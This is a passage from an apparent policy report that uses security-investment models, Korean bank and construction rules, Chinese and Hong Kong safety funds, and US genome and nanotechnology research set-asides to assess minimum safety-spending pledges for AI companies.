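| *α* | Best spending | Chance of a breach afterwards | Spending as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nothing | 50 percent | 0 percent |
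| 1 | $1.24 million | 22 percent | 25 percent |
| 10 | $0.61 million | 7 percent | 12 percent |

The best amount to spend is highest when protection is moderately productive, as in Jones's model of spending on AI risk. In the second family, a company should spend nothing when a breach is almost certain, because protecting the information would cost more than it saved.

The mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the 37 percent limit holds for a much wider class of functions. The condition is that no dollar removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The proof is short. Let *R* be the expected loss that remains when the company has spent the best amount, *z*. The last dollar saves exactly one dollar, so it removes a fraction 1/*R* of the remaining risk. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so the original expected loss was at least *R*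 × *e*^(*z*/*R*). As a share of the original loss, the spending is therefore at most

(*z*/*R*) × *e*^(−*z*/*R*)

and this expression is never greater than 1/*e*.

The limit can fail when protection works only once it is nearly complete. In 2006 Kjell Hausken showed this for cases in which the first dollars achieve little and later ones achieve more. The same year, Jan Willemson constructed an example that met Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions but justified spending 50 percent of the expected loss. By relaxing the assumptions slightly, Willemson could bring the share arbitrarily close to 100 percent. Suppose Larkfield could remove its whole $5 million expected loss only by replacing an old system for $4 million. It should then spend the $4 million, which is 80 percent of the expected loss. AI safety research could be similar if a half-finished method of controlling a model gives almost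 no protection.

The 37 percent is a ceiling on spending as a share of expected loss, so it can't be compared with a share of a budget. Take two companies that each spend $20 million on IT, one with an expected loss of $5 million and the other with $50 million. If *α* and *β* are both 1, the first should spend $1.24 million on security, or 6 percent of its IT budget, and the second should spend $6.07 million, or 30 percent. Under a rule requiring 9 percent, the first would spend too much and the second far too little.

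The company in Gordon and Loeb's model counts only its own losses. If an AI company counted everyone's, the ceiling of 37 percent of the expected loss might be too high to be useful. In Jones's rough calculation, a 1 percent risk of extinction amounts to an expected loss of about 1.8 years of consumption, so the ceiling would be about two-thirds of a year's consumption.

### South Korea's 5-5-7 rule

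On April 12, 2011, an attack crippled the computers of Nonghyup, a South Korean group of agricultural cooperatives with a large bank. At the end of 2010, Korean banks had been spending 3.4 percent of their IT budgets on security, compared with a global average of 4.6 percent across industries. Regulators first recommended at least 5 percent. They then wrote a broader standard into the regulation on electronic finance, as Lim and Kim (2016) recount in *A study on Information Protection Manpower and Budget Adequacy*. It has three minimums:

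- IT staff should make up 5 percent of all staff.
- Security staff should make up 5 percent of IT staff.
- Security spending should make up 7 percent of the IT budget.

A bank with 10,000 employees and an IT budget of $100 million would need 500 IT staff, 25 security staff and $7 million for security. But the regulation required firms only to "endeavour" to reach these levels. *최근의 보안이슈 및 금융IT 감독방향* (Kim, 2013), a presentation by a Korean financial supervisor, describes the staffing levels as recommendations. A firm that missed them had to publish the reason on its website. The rule was therefore stronger than a private promise, because the public could see which firms had fallen short, but much weaker than a legal quota.

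Lim and Kim give the central bank's figures for the financial sector, which covered 155 firms in 2014:

| Measure | Minimum | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT staff as a share of all staff | 5 percent | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Security staff as a share of IT staff | 5 percent | 5.4 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Security spending as a share of the IT budget | 7 percent | No figure | 9.2 | 10.3 |

The sector as a whole exceeded both security minimums but fell short of the minimum for IT staff. These are totals, so individual firms may have done better or worse. The number of security staff grew from 447 to 770 in two years, a rise of 72 percent.

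Missing the minimum for IT staff made the minimum for security staff easier to reach. The sector needed almost 12,000 IT staff to meet the first minimum in 2014 but had 9,136. If it had hired the rest without adding security specialists, the security share of IT staff would have been 6.4 percent instead of 8.4. An AI pledge would have the same flaw if it promised that a tenth of researchers would work on safety and a tenth of those safety researchers on one urgent problem. A company with too few safety researchers could then keep the second promise with fewer people on the urgent problem.

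The counting method also helped firms. A 2014 guideline let them count some outsourced workers as IT staff, even though the total number of staff excluded outsourced workers. A bank could therefore raise its percentage by using these contractors. The central bank's figures don't establish how many firms met the first minimum under the regulator's method.

Security spending grew from 3.2 percent of the sector's IT budgets at the end of 2010 to 10.3 percent in 2014, but it is unclear how much of this growth the rule caused. In March 2013 attackers struck Nonghyup again, along with Shinhan Bank and others. The government responded with other costly requirements, such as physically separating data centres from outside networks by the end of 2014. Firms might also have spent more after two large attacks even without a minimum share.

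Lim and Kim's main criticism is that regulators designed the rule for commercial banks. Nonghyup's local cooperatives employed about 63,000 people and left most of their computer security to a central federation, which could meet the rule by counting only its own employees. Lim and Kim calculated that the cooperatives needed 158 security specialists, but the federation had none dedicated to them. The rule applied to each legal entity, although the risk was spread across the whole group. A pledge that covered Google DeepMind but not the rest of Google could leave a similar gap.

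Lim and Kim also wanted regulators to raise the minimums to 8 percent for security staff and 9 percent for security spending, to match newer international averages. The Korean financial sector already exceeded both figures. Another weakness is that a minimum tied to the average can keep rising simply because firms below the average catch up, whether or not the danger is growing at the same rate.

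The ratios appear to have expired at the start of 2020, as Korean regulators left more of these choices to firms. Kim's 2013 presentation already described a shift from outside control to self-regulation. After large data breaches in 2025 at companies such as SK Telecom and Coupang, lawmakers relied more on penalties and on the duties of executives. According to *기타정책동향*, a summary of policy changes by the Korean law firm Hwawoo, from September 2026 the maximum fine for the worst privacy violations rises from 3 to 10 percent of a company's revenue. The higher maximum applies to violations that affect at least 10 million people, or that a company repeats within three years through intent or gross negligence. From October 2026, companies must also give their security chief the rank of an executive.

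In the Gordon–Loeb model, a fine increases security spending without anyone choosing a percentage. If a breach at Larkfield would also bring a $10 million fine, the company's expected loss doubles to $10 million. With *α* and *β* both at 1, its best spending rises from $1.24 million to $2.16 million. But this works only if the company expects to pay the fine. No fine could make an AI company bear the full cost of a catastrophe, and the company might not survive to pay one.

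### Government targets of 8 percent

Israel, in a 2015 cabinet resolution, and Singapore, in its 2016 cybersecurity strategy, reportedly set aside at least 8 percent of government IT spending for cybersecurity. It is unclear whether either government met its target. To show that it had, a government would need to publish each ministry's annual spending on security and on IT, using the same definitions throughout.

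A target of 8 percent is also slightly below the 9 percent average in the European survey, so a typical organisation could meet it without doing anything new. An organisation below the target might meet it by changing what it counts as security spending. In the invented example above, the share fell to 7.2 percent after the IT budget grew to €25 million. Counting the security in the organisation's cloud contracts would raise the share to 8.4 percent.

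## Laws that reserve a share of project cost for accident prevention

Builders in mainland China, South Korea and Hong Kong work under rules that reserve part of a project's price for preventing accidents. These are stricter than South Korea's rule for banks, which only required banks to try to reach its minimum shares. The construction rules are the closest equivalents in engineering to the compulsory minimum that the AI Futures Project proposed for AI companies.

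The main reason for such rules is competitive tendering. A client usually invites several builders to bid and often takes the lowest bid. Guard rails and safety officers cost money, so a builder who skimps on them can underbid one who doesn't. Larkfield, the fictional AI company, had a similar problem, since it would have fallen behind Westmere if it alone had raised its safety share.

### China's work-safety funds

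China's finance and emergency-management ministries set out the current rules in *Measures for Setting Aside and Using Enterprise Work-Safety Funds* (2022). The measures cover twelve groups of industries. Each company must set aside money under a formula, keep separate accounts for it and spend it only on safety. Some of the formulas are:

| Industry | Base | Amount to set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | Tonnes mined each month | 5 yuan a tonne in open-cast mines, up to 50 in mines prone to bursts of gas or rock |
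| Construction | Cost of construction and installation | 1.5 percent for roads and ports, 3 percent for buildings and railways, 3.5 percent for mines |
| Transport | Last year's revenue | 1 percent for ordinary freight, 1.5 percent for passengers and dangerous goods |
| Dangerous chemicals and similar goods | Last year's revenue | 4.5 percent of the first 10 million yuan, falling in steps to 0.2 percent above 1 billion |
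| Fireworks | Last year's revenue | 4 percent of the first 10 million yuan, falling to 2.5 percent above 20 million |

The rates apply in bands, as with income tax, but they fall as revenue rises. A chemical company with revenue of 10 million yuan owes 450,000 yuan, or 4.5 percent, while one with 2 billion owes about 9.4 million, or 0.47 percent. The rates also depend on how dangerous the industry is, so a fireworks company with revenue of 2 billion yuan would owe about 50 million. A falling rate makes sense if a large plant can share one rescue team among many workshops, but it would make less sense for AI companies if the largest ones also build the most dangerous models.

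Builders may use the money for nine kinds of expense, including protective barriers, rescue equipment, protective clothing, training, inspections and liability insurance, and for anything else "directly related" to safety. They may not use it for their own employees' wages, or for safety equipment that the law requires a new plant to have from the start. Companies must first spend the money on meeting legal safety standards and on corrections that inspectors have ordered, so much of it can pay for things they would have had to do anyway.

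Outside construction, companies carry unspent money over to the next year. A company that spends less than 60 percent of the year's amount must disclose this and send the authorities a written explanation, reviewed by its board or shareholders, by the end of the following April. If the balance reaches three times the previous year's amount, the company stops adding to it until the balance falls below that level. A parent company may also collect part of its subsidiaries' funds. The subsidiaries record the transfer as safety spending, even if the parent hasn't yet bought anything with it.

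### One building contract

Suppose a Chinese client wants an office block that will cost 200 million yuan to build. At 3 percent, the safety money is 6 million. Every bidder must list this sum on a separate line and may not cut it to win. The client must pay the builder at least 3 million within a month of the start of work. In a month when the builder completes a tenth of the project, it books 600,000 yuan to the safety account. If a subcontractor's part of the safety money is 1.5 million, the builder must pay the subcontractor at least 750,000 within a month of the subcontractor's start and supervise how it is used. If the receipts at the end show 5.2 million yuan of permitted spending, the remaining 800,000 goes back to the client.

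A safety budget set as a percentage of the price still shrinks when a builder bids lower. A builder who bid 170 million yuan for the job would need to list only 5.1 million for safety. The Chinese transport ministry's draft rules on safety funds for road and waterway projects would prevent this by calculating the sum from the client's maximum price and giving it to all bidders as a fixed figure. Chongqing's draft rules for local railways set a minimum of 3 percent but calculate the cost of extra geological forecasting separately, from the amount of work in the design. An AI pledge could similarly set a percentage and cover the full cost of particular tests separately, so that an expensive test did not use up the money for everything else.

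Officials inspect how builders handle the money. An inspection form for building and municipal works, published in February 2023, has columns for the amounts firms should have set aside, did set aside, spent properly and spent improperly, and for the number of firms that had to make corrections. The form suggests that officials expect some misuse, but it can't show how much they found. The emergency ministry's research centre has also helped build an online system for collecting companies' figures. The 2022 measures require local authorities to analyse the figures regularly but don't require them to publish the figures.

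A company that sets aside too little or misuses the money must correct this by a deadline and can face penalties under the laws on work safety and accounting. Clients who pay late and builders who divert the money also risk punishment.

Good paperwork is weak evidence that the money improved safety. A model spending plan on the website of a local authority in Linyi uses red text for the words a firm should change, such as its name, the date and its managers' licence numbers. The instructions say to adapt the plan to the firm's own circumstances, but a firm could change only the red words and still have a well-organized plan for spending 3 percent.

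### South Korea's safety and health management cost

South Korea's scheme began in February 1988, according to Lee, Jung and colleagues (2010), in *건설업 산업안전보건관리비의 현황 및 문제점 분석*. The client must include the safety money in the contract price. The base is the cost of materials and direct labour, and the rate depends on the type and size of the project. These are the labour ministry's rates from January 2025, which anyone drafting a contract should check against its latest notice:

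| Type of work | Base below 500 million won | 500 million to 5 billion won | 5 billion won or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 3.11 percent | 2.28 percent plus 4.325 million won | 2.37 percent |
| Civil engineering | 3.15 percent | 2.53 percent plus 3.3 million won | 2.60 percent |
| Heavy construction, such as dams | 3.64 percent | 3.05 percent plus 2.975 million won | 3.11 percent |
| Special construction | 2.07 percent | 1.59 percent plus 2.45 million won | 1.64 percent |

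For a South Korean building with 8 billion won of materials and direct labour, the safety money is about 190 million won, or 2.4 percent of those costs. If the whole contract costs 12 billion won, the safety money is 1.6 percent of the price. China's 3 percent rate for buildings applies to a broader total, so the Chinese requirement is nearly twice as large, although the two headline rates are fairly close.

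The permitted expenses include safety facilities, protective equipment, training, health protection, outside inspections and measures that follow from a risk assessment. They also include the wages of safety and health managers, which Chinese companies must pay from other funds. If a manager has other duties, only half the wage counts. The scheme generally excludes equipment that also serves another purpose. A pledge of AI safety staff could use the same wage rule for people with divided jobs, so that nobody has to record every hour.

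Lee and colleagues reported that the Korean ministry used to list each item that builders could buy with the reserved money. Builders were afraid to buy useful items that were not on the list, and they sent officials many questions. In 2012 the ministry switched to defining eight categories and listing only what builders could not buy, as the trade magazine *설비건설* (2012) reported. The new approach reduces paperwork, but it also lets builders buy anything the drafters forgot to bar.

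The ministry has also dealt with late spending. OpenAI's commitment had this weakness, so the company could leave most of its promised compute until the fourth year. The 2002 revision of the Korean rules contains a schedule that ties safety spending to progress on the building, with exceptions if a supervisor agrees. Under the current schedule, a builder must have spent at least half of the money when the project is half finished, and at least 90 percent when it is 90 percent finished. But the 2002 revision also deleted a duty to spend at least the full amount reserved.

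The client or its supervisor checks the spending records at least once every six months. The client can then reclaim money that the builder has misused or not spent. This power matters more than the fine for misuse, which is at most 10 million won, about 5 percent of the safety money in the example above.

Lee and colleagues credit the scheme with a large part in reducing construction accidents, but the 1988 rules applied nationwide, so a later fall in accidents could have had other causes. The researchers also complained that the rules put very different kinds of work in the same class. *Operational Status of OSH Management Costs and an Assessment of the Revised Costing Standards* examines whether the latest rates ease a shortage of safety money in civil engineering. It uses data from 144 sites of the public housing corporation and mainly measures each site's safety money per month, which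 can show where money is short but not whether more of it prevents injuries. A comparison of accidents before and after the new rates would also have to account for a law that has made executives criminally liable for fatal accidents since 2022.

### Hong Kong's Pay for Safety Scheme

Hong Kong's government pays builders for completing safety tasks instead of checking what they spend. It introduced the Pay for Safety Scheme in its public works contracts in 1996. The scheme generally covered contracts of at least HK$20 million lasting more than six months. *An empirical survey of the benefits of implementing Pay for Safety Scheme* (Chan, Chan and Choi, 2010) reports that about 2 percent of the contract sum went to safety items. On a HK$500 million contract, a builder could therefore earn about HK$10 million for safety work.

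Before tendering, the client sets prices for the safety items that are the same for all bidders. The items include safety officers, training sessions and committee meetings. Each month, the client pays the builder for the items it has completed satisfactorily. In its guidelines, the Construction Industry Council (2012), an industry body, estimates that such items make up 0.5 to 2 percent of the cost of a typical project. It says the largest source of payment is a weekly safety walk, in which representatives of the client and the builder inspect the site together and agree on a time for correcting any faults. If the builder doesn't correct them, it gets no payment for that week. When the government launched the scheme, it warned that persistent offenders could lose the right to bid for public work.

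The money is hard to divert because the builder has to do the work before being paid for it. A builder could still be paid for a training session that nobody listened to. According to the Development Bureau's *Construction Site Safety Manual* (2018), the government later simplified the scheme by ending separate payments for safety plans and turning three items, including induction training, into lump sums. This reduced paperwork, but also the counting of individual sessions.

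### Whether accidents fell

After the scheme began, the accident rate for Hong Kong's whole construction industry fell by 75.6 percent between 1998 and 2007, to 60.6 accidents per 1,000 workers, and deaths fell from 56 to 19. The scheme can't explain most of this on its own, because private builders could not join a similar voluntary scheme until 2005, and only 54 sites had done so by February 2009.

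Later figures allow a comparison between public works and the industry as a whole. The Development Bureau's *Accident Rates for Public Works Contracts and the Construction Industry* (2026) gives these rates per 1,000 workers:

| | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable accidents, public works | 10.5 | 4.8 | −54 percent |
| Reportable accidents, whole industry | 34.5 | 21.3 | −38 percent |
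| Deaths, public works | 0.13 | 0.05 | Too few to judge |
| Deaths, whole industry | 0.11 | 0.18 | No steady trend |

The 2025 comparison overstates the safety of public works, whose accident rate was less than a quarter of the industry's. The bureau calculates the public works rate by converting hours worked into an equivalent number of workers, while the industry's rate comes from the labour department's own statistics. The kinds of work also differ. In 2025 the accident rate was 8.3 on the architectural department's contracts and 0.6 on the water department's, although both departments follow the same safety manual.

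Deaths may be a better measure, because they are harder to hide than injuries. Over the ten years, the yearly death rate averaged about 0.09 on public works and 0.16 in the industry as a whole. This difference is sizeable but much smaller than the one for all accidents, and the public works rate is based on only 28 deaths.

Other changes could have prevented accidents, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the payments. The government added independent safety audits to its contract rules one day after it added the payments, and a training course for workers the following year. Public housing sites have had surprise inspections since 2013, according to the Housing Authority, which runs its own version of the scheme. In 2023 the government began scoring contractors partly on electronic site-safety systems, as the Development Bureau's *Score Card for Assessment of Site Safety Performance* (2023)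 describes.

In 2009, Chan and colleagues sent 329 questionnaires to people who had worked under the scheme. They analysed 145 replies, about half from clients and half from builders. Respondents rated nine possible benefits of the scheme from 1 to 5. More safety training came first, with an average of 4.01, and a lower accident rate came seventh. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that the scheme pays for precautions and affects accidents only indirectly. The survey is good evidence that builders carried out the tasks but weaker evidence about injuries, since respondents gave their opinions and the study had no comparison group.

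Chan and colleagues also cite a government review that found contracts in the scheme were generally safer than similar contracts outside it. The contracts outside it were often smaller or shorter, so their builders may have had less experience or weaker management. A fairer study would compare contracts just above and just below the HK$20 million threshold, whose builders should be similar.

### What an AI pledge could borrow

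A safety share measures only effort, a problem that task-based payments like Hong Kong's could help with. Larkfield could agree on a set of experiments with an outside reviewer, and count the GPU-hours spent on them only after the reviewer confirmed that Larkfield had run the experiments properly and written up the results. Hours spent on an abandoned or careless project would then not count. But Larkfield would have a reason to choose experiments sure to finish, so the reviewer should give full credit for a well-run experiment with a disappointing result.

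Taking safety spending out of competitive bidding is harder to copy. A construction client can set the same safety budget for every bidder, but Larkfield and Westmere have no such client, so only a government could set one for both of them.

Returning unspent money also requires a client. A Chinese builder gains nothing by leaving safety money unspent, because the client gets it back, though the builder has a reason to buy unnecessary equipment before the project ends, and the client has a reason not to complain if the builder spends too little. If Larkfield took back its own unused safety hours, it could give them to capability research and so benefit from using too few on safety. It could avoid this by promising unused hours to outside safety researchers, a use of compute that the AI Futures Project's proposal already allows. The researchers would need to get the hours in time to use them,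 so Larkfield would have to settle the balance every few months, as Korean clients do when they check a builder's records.

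## Shares of public research budgets reserved for safety and ethics

A government can also reserve part of its own research budget, without having to inspect thousands of builders. Since 1993, US law has required the national genome institute to spend at least 5 percent of certain research money on ethical, legal and social questions. For nanotechnology, a draft bill in Congress would have set a minimum of 10 percent for safety research, but no minimum became law. The share of US nanotechnology research money spent on safety rose to about 7 percent and then fell to about 2 percent.

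### Five percent of the genome budget

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and worked out nearly the whole sequence of human DNA. Its planners worried that, for a time, doctors would be able to detect genetic diseases but not treat them, and that insurers and employers might use test results against people. James Watson, the project's first director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), called for a programme to study such problems alongside the science. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of NIH, now runs that programme. NHGRI quotes Jean McEwen, a later director of the programme, as saying that it began "almost as an afterthought".

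The institute first committed 3 percent of its budget and later 5 percent, according to NHGRI. Congress made the higher figure a legal duty in June 1993. The provision, *42 U.S.C. § 285s. Purpose of Institute*, requires the director to make "not less than 5 percent" of certain appropriations available for this work each year. The only exception is a year when too few proposals pass scientific and ethical review, which the director must certify to a committee in each house of Congress.

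In fiscal year 2023 the set-aside was $23.53 million, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The institute calculates it as 5 percent of its extramural budget, which pays for research at universities and other outside bodies. That implies an extramural budget of about $471 million, out of a total appropriation of about $663 million, so the programme received about 3.5 percent of the total. The 5 percent is a legal minimum, but it seems to have become the normal amount.

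NIH spent about $2.7 billion on the genome project, and its partner, the US energy department, spent about $1 billion. If NIH had given 5 percent throughout and the energy department 3 percent, the two would have spent about $165 million on ethical, legal and social research during the project. The true figure is probably a little lower, because NIH started at 3 percent.

### What the money produced

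The programme largely created a new academic field. It paid for studies of how to offer genetic tests, obtain consent and keep results private, and it trained researchers from law, history and other disciplines. The U.S. Department of Energy published lists of its grants and abstracts of the work, so outsiders could see what it had funded. The department's *HGP Research Area* still collects them.

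The programme's effect on policy is harder to establish. In 2008, 18 years after it began, Congress banned health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. Research from the programme informed the long debate that led to the ban, but so did patients' groups and well-publicised cases.

Critics complained early on that the programme had no way to turn research into decisions. A House committee argued in 1992 that the country needed a separate body to review genetic policy, because an agency that awards research grants can't easily write rules. NIH and the energy department had a joint working group with some policy role, but its chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996 in a dispute over its independence, and the agencies then disbanded it. *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress* (Benowitz) reported that companies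 and institutions were setting up their own ethics branches to handle policy issues the programme had left unresolved. Paul Billings of Stanford told the magazine that the programme had fallen short in creating a "regulatory arena". By contrast, *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates* (Hoke) described the programme's growing influence on decision-makers as its first results came in.

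Both views could be right, because the law guaranteed money for research but did not require anyone to use the findings. A pledge of AI safety compute can have the same gap. A company could give its safety team every promised GPU-hour and then release a model that the team had advised against.

The set-aside also covers a smaller share of genetic research than it once did, because other parts of NIH now do a great deal of that research and the 5 percent rule applies only to the genome institute. The programme's advisers argued in a report, available from ELSIhub, that the rest of NIH should help pay for the ethics research.

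### Calls for a tenth of nanotechnology research

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at a scale of billionths of a metre. Materials can behave differently at that size, which makes them useful but makes it harder to predict whether they are poisonous. The US government has coordinated its research through the National Nanotechnology Initiative since 2001. The initiative has no central budget. Its total is the sum of what each agency spends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*.

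Maynard (2008), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, asked a House committee to reserve at least 10 percent of the federal nanotechnology research budget for research on risks to health, safety and the environment. At least $50 million a year would go to research on urgent questions from regulators and industry, and the rest would fund more exploratory work. The $50 million figure came from an assessment of short-term research needs, but the 10 percent share, which amounted to about three times as much, did not.

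A draft bill included the 10 percent minimum, according to *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research* from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, where Maynard was chief science adviser. The version that reached the House floor, the *National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, would have created a public database listing each safety project, the agency that paid for it and its funding history. The House passed the bill by 407 votes to 6, but the Senate never acted on it. The House passed a nearly identical bill in 2009, and the Senate didn't act on that one either.

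The following shares come from Congressional Research Service spending figures and, for 2024 onwards, from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). The 2006 safety figure comes from the initiative itself.

| Fiscal year | Safety research, $ million | All nanotechnology research, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
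| 2006 | 37.7 | 1,351 | 2.8 percent |
| 2007 | 48.3 | 1,424 | 3.4 percent |
| 2008 | 67.9 | 1,554 | 4.4 percent |
| 2009, without stimulus money | 74.5 | 1,702 | 4.4 percent |
| 2010 | 90.2 | 1,913 | 4.7 percent |
| 2011 | 88.0 | 1,847 | 4.8 percent |
| 2012 | 109.9 | 1,857 | 5.9 percent |
| 2013 | 115.1 | 1,550 | 7.4 percent |
| 2014 | 102.1 | 1,574 | 6.5 percent |
| 2015, estimate | 98.9 | 1,488 | 6.6 percent |
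| 2016, request | 105.4 | 1,495 | 7.0 percent |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2,248 | 2.4 percent |
| 2025, estimate | 49.1 | 2,122 | 2.3 percent |
| 2026, request | 15.5 | 1,449 | 1.1 percent |

Most of the 2013 jump in the safety share came from a fall in total spending. The defence department's reported nanotechnology spending fell by $256 million that year. If the total had stayed at its 2012 level, the safety share would have been 6.2 percent instead of 7.4 percent.

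The later fall is real, since the safety figure halved between the 2016 request and 2024 while the total grew by half. The category is now called "responsible development" and also covers ethical and social questions, so safety research alone may have fallen further. The 2026 request includes no nanotechnology money for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers and had $10.5 million for nanotechnology in 2024. Congress can give agencies more or less than the president requests.

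The National Nanotechnology Initiative once announced that safety research had passed 10 percent of its budget. It reached that figure for the 2016 budget by adding about 3 percent from its priority research programmes, which covered subjects such as solar energy, electronics and sensors, to the 7 percent in the safety category. That 3 percent was about $45 million, or nearly a fifth of those programmes' budget. Some of that work may well have improved safety, but without a list of the projects, nobody outside the initiative could tell how much.

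### The audit of 2008

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 119 projects that five agencies had reported as safety research in the 2006 figure. Its staff independently read the projects' abstracts and grant applications, then discussed the doubtful ones with the agencies. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) found that 22 of the projects, or 18 percent, were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. These 22 accounted for $6.5 million of the $37 million the agencies had reported.

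Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to solve other environmental or safety problems, such as filtering water better, cleaning up polluted soil and detecting toxic gases at work. The National Science Foundation had funded 20 of the 22, and those 20 made up 30 percent of the money it reported as safety research.

The agencies had an innocent explanation. Until 2004 the initiative had a category for research that used nanotechnology to improve the environment. When a new set of categories dropped it, officials put the existing projects under safety, the closest remaining category. They also had no guidance on dividing a project between two categories. An AI company could make the same mistake by counting a model that finds flaws in other people's software as AI safety work, although the model makes the world safer without making AI itself safer.

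Other errors made the official total too low. It left out 15 projects on which the FDA spent operating funds between 2004 and 2007. It also left out NIH research on drug delivery, which produced useful evidence about toxicity but had a different main purpose.

GAO recommended clearer guidance, and the White House science office broadly agreed but had issued no new guidance by February 2012. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) found that 43 of the 236 projects for 2010, again 18 percent, were not clearly directed at risks. They accounted for $15.5 million of the $91.4 million. Officials at the National Science Foundation said they had reported any project with some relevance to safety, although the definition required safety to be the main purpose.

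### Thirteen million dollars or thirty-eight

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies produced a much lower count for 2006 than either the government or GAO. It graded each project by relevance to risk, from marginal to high, and found only $13 million of highly relevant research. It accused the government of substantially inflating its figure. Set out by definition, however, the various counts fit together fairly well:

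| What counts as safety research in 2006 | Counted by | $ million | Share of all nanotechnology research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any relevance, 246 projects | Government research strategy | 68 | 5.0 percent |
| Main purpose, as agencies reported it | Government budget | 37.7 | 2.8 percent |
| High or substantial relevance, wider list of projects | Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | 37.8 | 2.8 percent |
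| Main purpose, after checking | GAO | 30.5 | 2.3 percent |
| High or substantial relevance, government's list | Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | 28.9 | 2.1 percent |
| High relevance, wider list | Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | 20.4 | 1.5 percent |
| High relevance, government's list | Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | 12.8 | 0.9 percent |

The strictest count of projects on the government's list gives a total one third of the official figure. Including projects of substantial relevance more than doubles that total and brings it close to GAO's. Most of the dispute was therefore about how relevant a project had to be to count. Judging by GAO's count, real misclassification explains about $7 million of the $25 million gap.

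Maynard accepted that all 246 projects had some relevance and that the government was right to list them, but objected that it gave one large total without grading the projects or publishing what each one cost. Analysts could make the independent count only because they had a list of projects and could find most of the budgets elsewhere. AI companies publish no such list, so nobody can make a similar count for the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic reported.

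### Public money for AI safety

A narrow estimate of public spending on AI safety counts only bodies and programmes that governments created for the safety of advanced AI. The largest is the UK's AI Security Institute, which puts its funding at about £66 million a year. Congress provided $10 million for its American counterpart in fiscal year 2024. The European Commission has offered a contract of about €9 million for technical help assessing the dangers of general-purpose models.

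US agencies outside defence spend a total of about $3 billion a year on AI research. The European Commission says it invests about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programmes, and the UK's main public research funder has announced £1.6 billion for AI over four years. These figures are rough and may be out of date, since they come from announcements made between 2023 and 2026.

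| | Safety of advanced AI, $ million a year | Public AI research, $ million a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 88 | 620, including the institute | 14 percent |
| European Union | At most 10 | 1,150 | At most 0.9 percent |
| United States | 10 | 3,000 | 0.3 percent |
| Total | 108 | 4,770 | 2.3 percent |

The British share is somewhat too high as a measure of research, because the institute also tests companies' models and advises ministers. The American share may be too low, because the National Science Foundation also ran a $20 million programme on safe learning systems from 2023, with help from private donors, and defence agencies fund some relevant work. Canada's institute, with C$50 million over five years, would add only about $7 million a year to the total.

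A broad estimate would include ordinary grants for research on fairness, privacy, reliability and explaining a model's decisions. None of these governments publishes a total for such work, so any estimate requires an assumption. If this work receives 5 to 10 percent of the remaining AI research budgets, public spending on safety rises to between $340 million and $570 million, or 7 to 12 percent of the total AI research budgets. Estimates therefore range from about 2 to 12 percent, mostly because definitions of safety research differ, as with nanotechnology.

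The broad estimate is the fairer comparison with the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues asked of public funders, because their proposal also covers ethical use. A third of these budgets would be about $1.6 billion a year, roughly three to five times the broad estimate and 15 times the narrow one.

Public spending on safety is far smaller than private spending. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute. The narrow public total is about 0.3 percent of that, and the top of the broad range is about 1.4 percent. If the rough estimate of $300 million a quarter for its safety research is right, Anthropic spends more on that research in six weeks than these governments spend in a year under the narrow definition. Even a third of public AI research budgets would equal only about 4 percent of Anthropic's compute spending. Because public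 budgets are too small to match the companies' spending, the best reason for public funding is that it pays for researchers who don't depend on the companies.

### How fast the field could grow

Spending on nanotechnology safety is one indication of how quickly a small research field can absorb new money. By GAO's stricter counts, it grew from $30.5 million in 2006 to $76 million in 2010, or about 26 percent a year, so the growth was not just relabelling. At that rate, AI safety spending would take about 12 years to grow from the narrow estimate to one third of today's public AI research budgets, or four to seven years from the broad estimate.

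However, the nanotechnology figures reflect what agencies chose to spend, and the field might have been able to use more. AI safety could probably grow faster, because funders can buy compute immediately and attract engineers who already work on AI. The UK institute began only in 2023, and its grant programme for alignment research grew from £15 million at its opening in July 2025 to £27 million by February 2026. If spending doubled every two years, the narrow total would reach one third in about eight years. Much faster growth would probably mean funding weaker proposals, because new researchers take years to train and need experienced researchers to supervise them.

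### Why the genome share lasted

The clearest difference between the two programmes is that only the genome institute's share is set by statute. A president who wanted to cut the institute's ethics research below 5 percent would have to persuade Congress to change or override the law. Nanotechnology agencies could reduce their safety research through ordinary budget decisions, and no single agency was responsible for the overall share.

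The genome institute also had a separate programme with its own staff and calls for proposals. Researchers applied for money to study ethical, legal or social questions, so the purpose of a grant was usually clear before anyone spent it. Nanotechnology agencies funded projects for many reasons, and the errors arose when they sorted those projects into categories for the budget report. An AI company that gave its safety researchers a separate allocation would avoid some of these errors, though it would still have to decide which dual-use projects could use that allocation.

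Published project lists and outside audits did less than the law to protect funding. They let critics and GAO find mistakes in the nanotechnology figures, but the error rate was the same four years later, which suggests that audits achieve little if agencies can ignore them. With only two programmes to compare, the law's effect is hard to separate from other causes. Ethics research took a small part of a popular institute's budget, so it might have survived without legal protection.

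The genome law's exception may be its most useful part for a government that wants to reserve money for AI safety. A legislature could set the share well above current spending and let the funding agency spend less in any year when it publicly certified that it had too few good proposals. The genome law doesn't require unused money to stay available for the same purpose, but an AI law should. Otherwise, an agency could gain money for its other research by setting the standard for safety proposals too high.

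## Checking and enforcing a commitment

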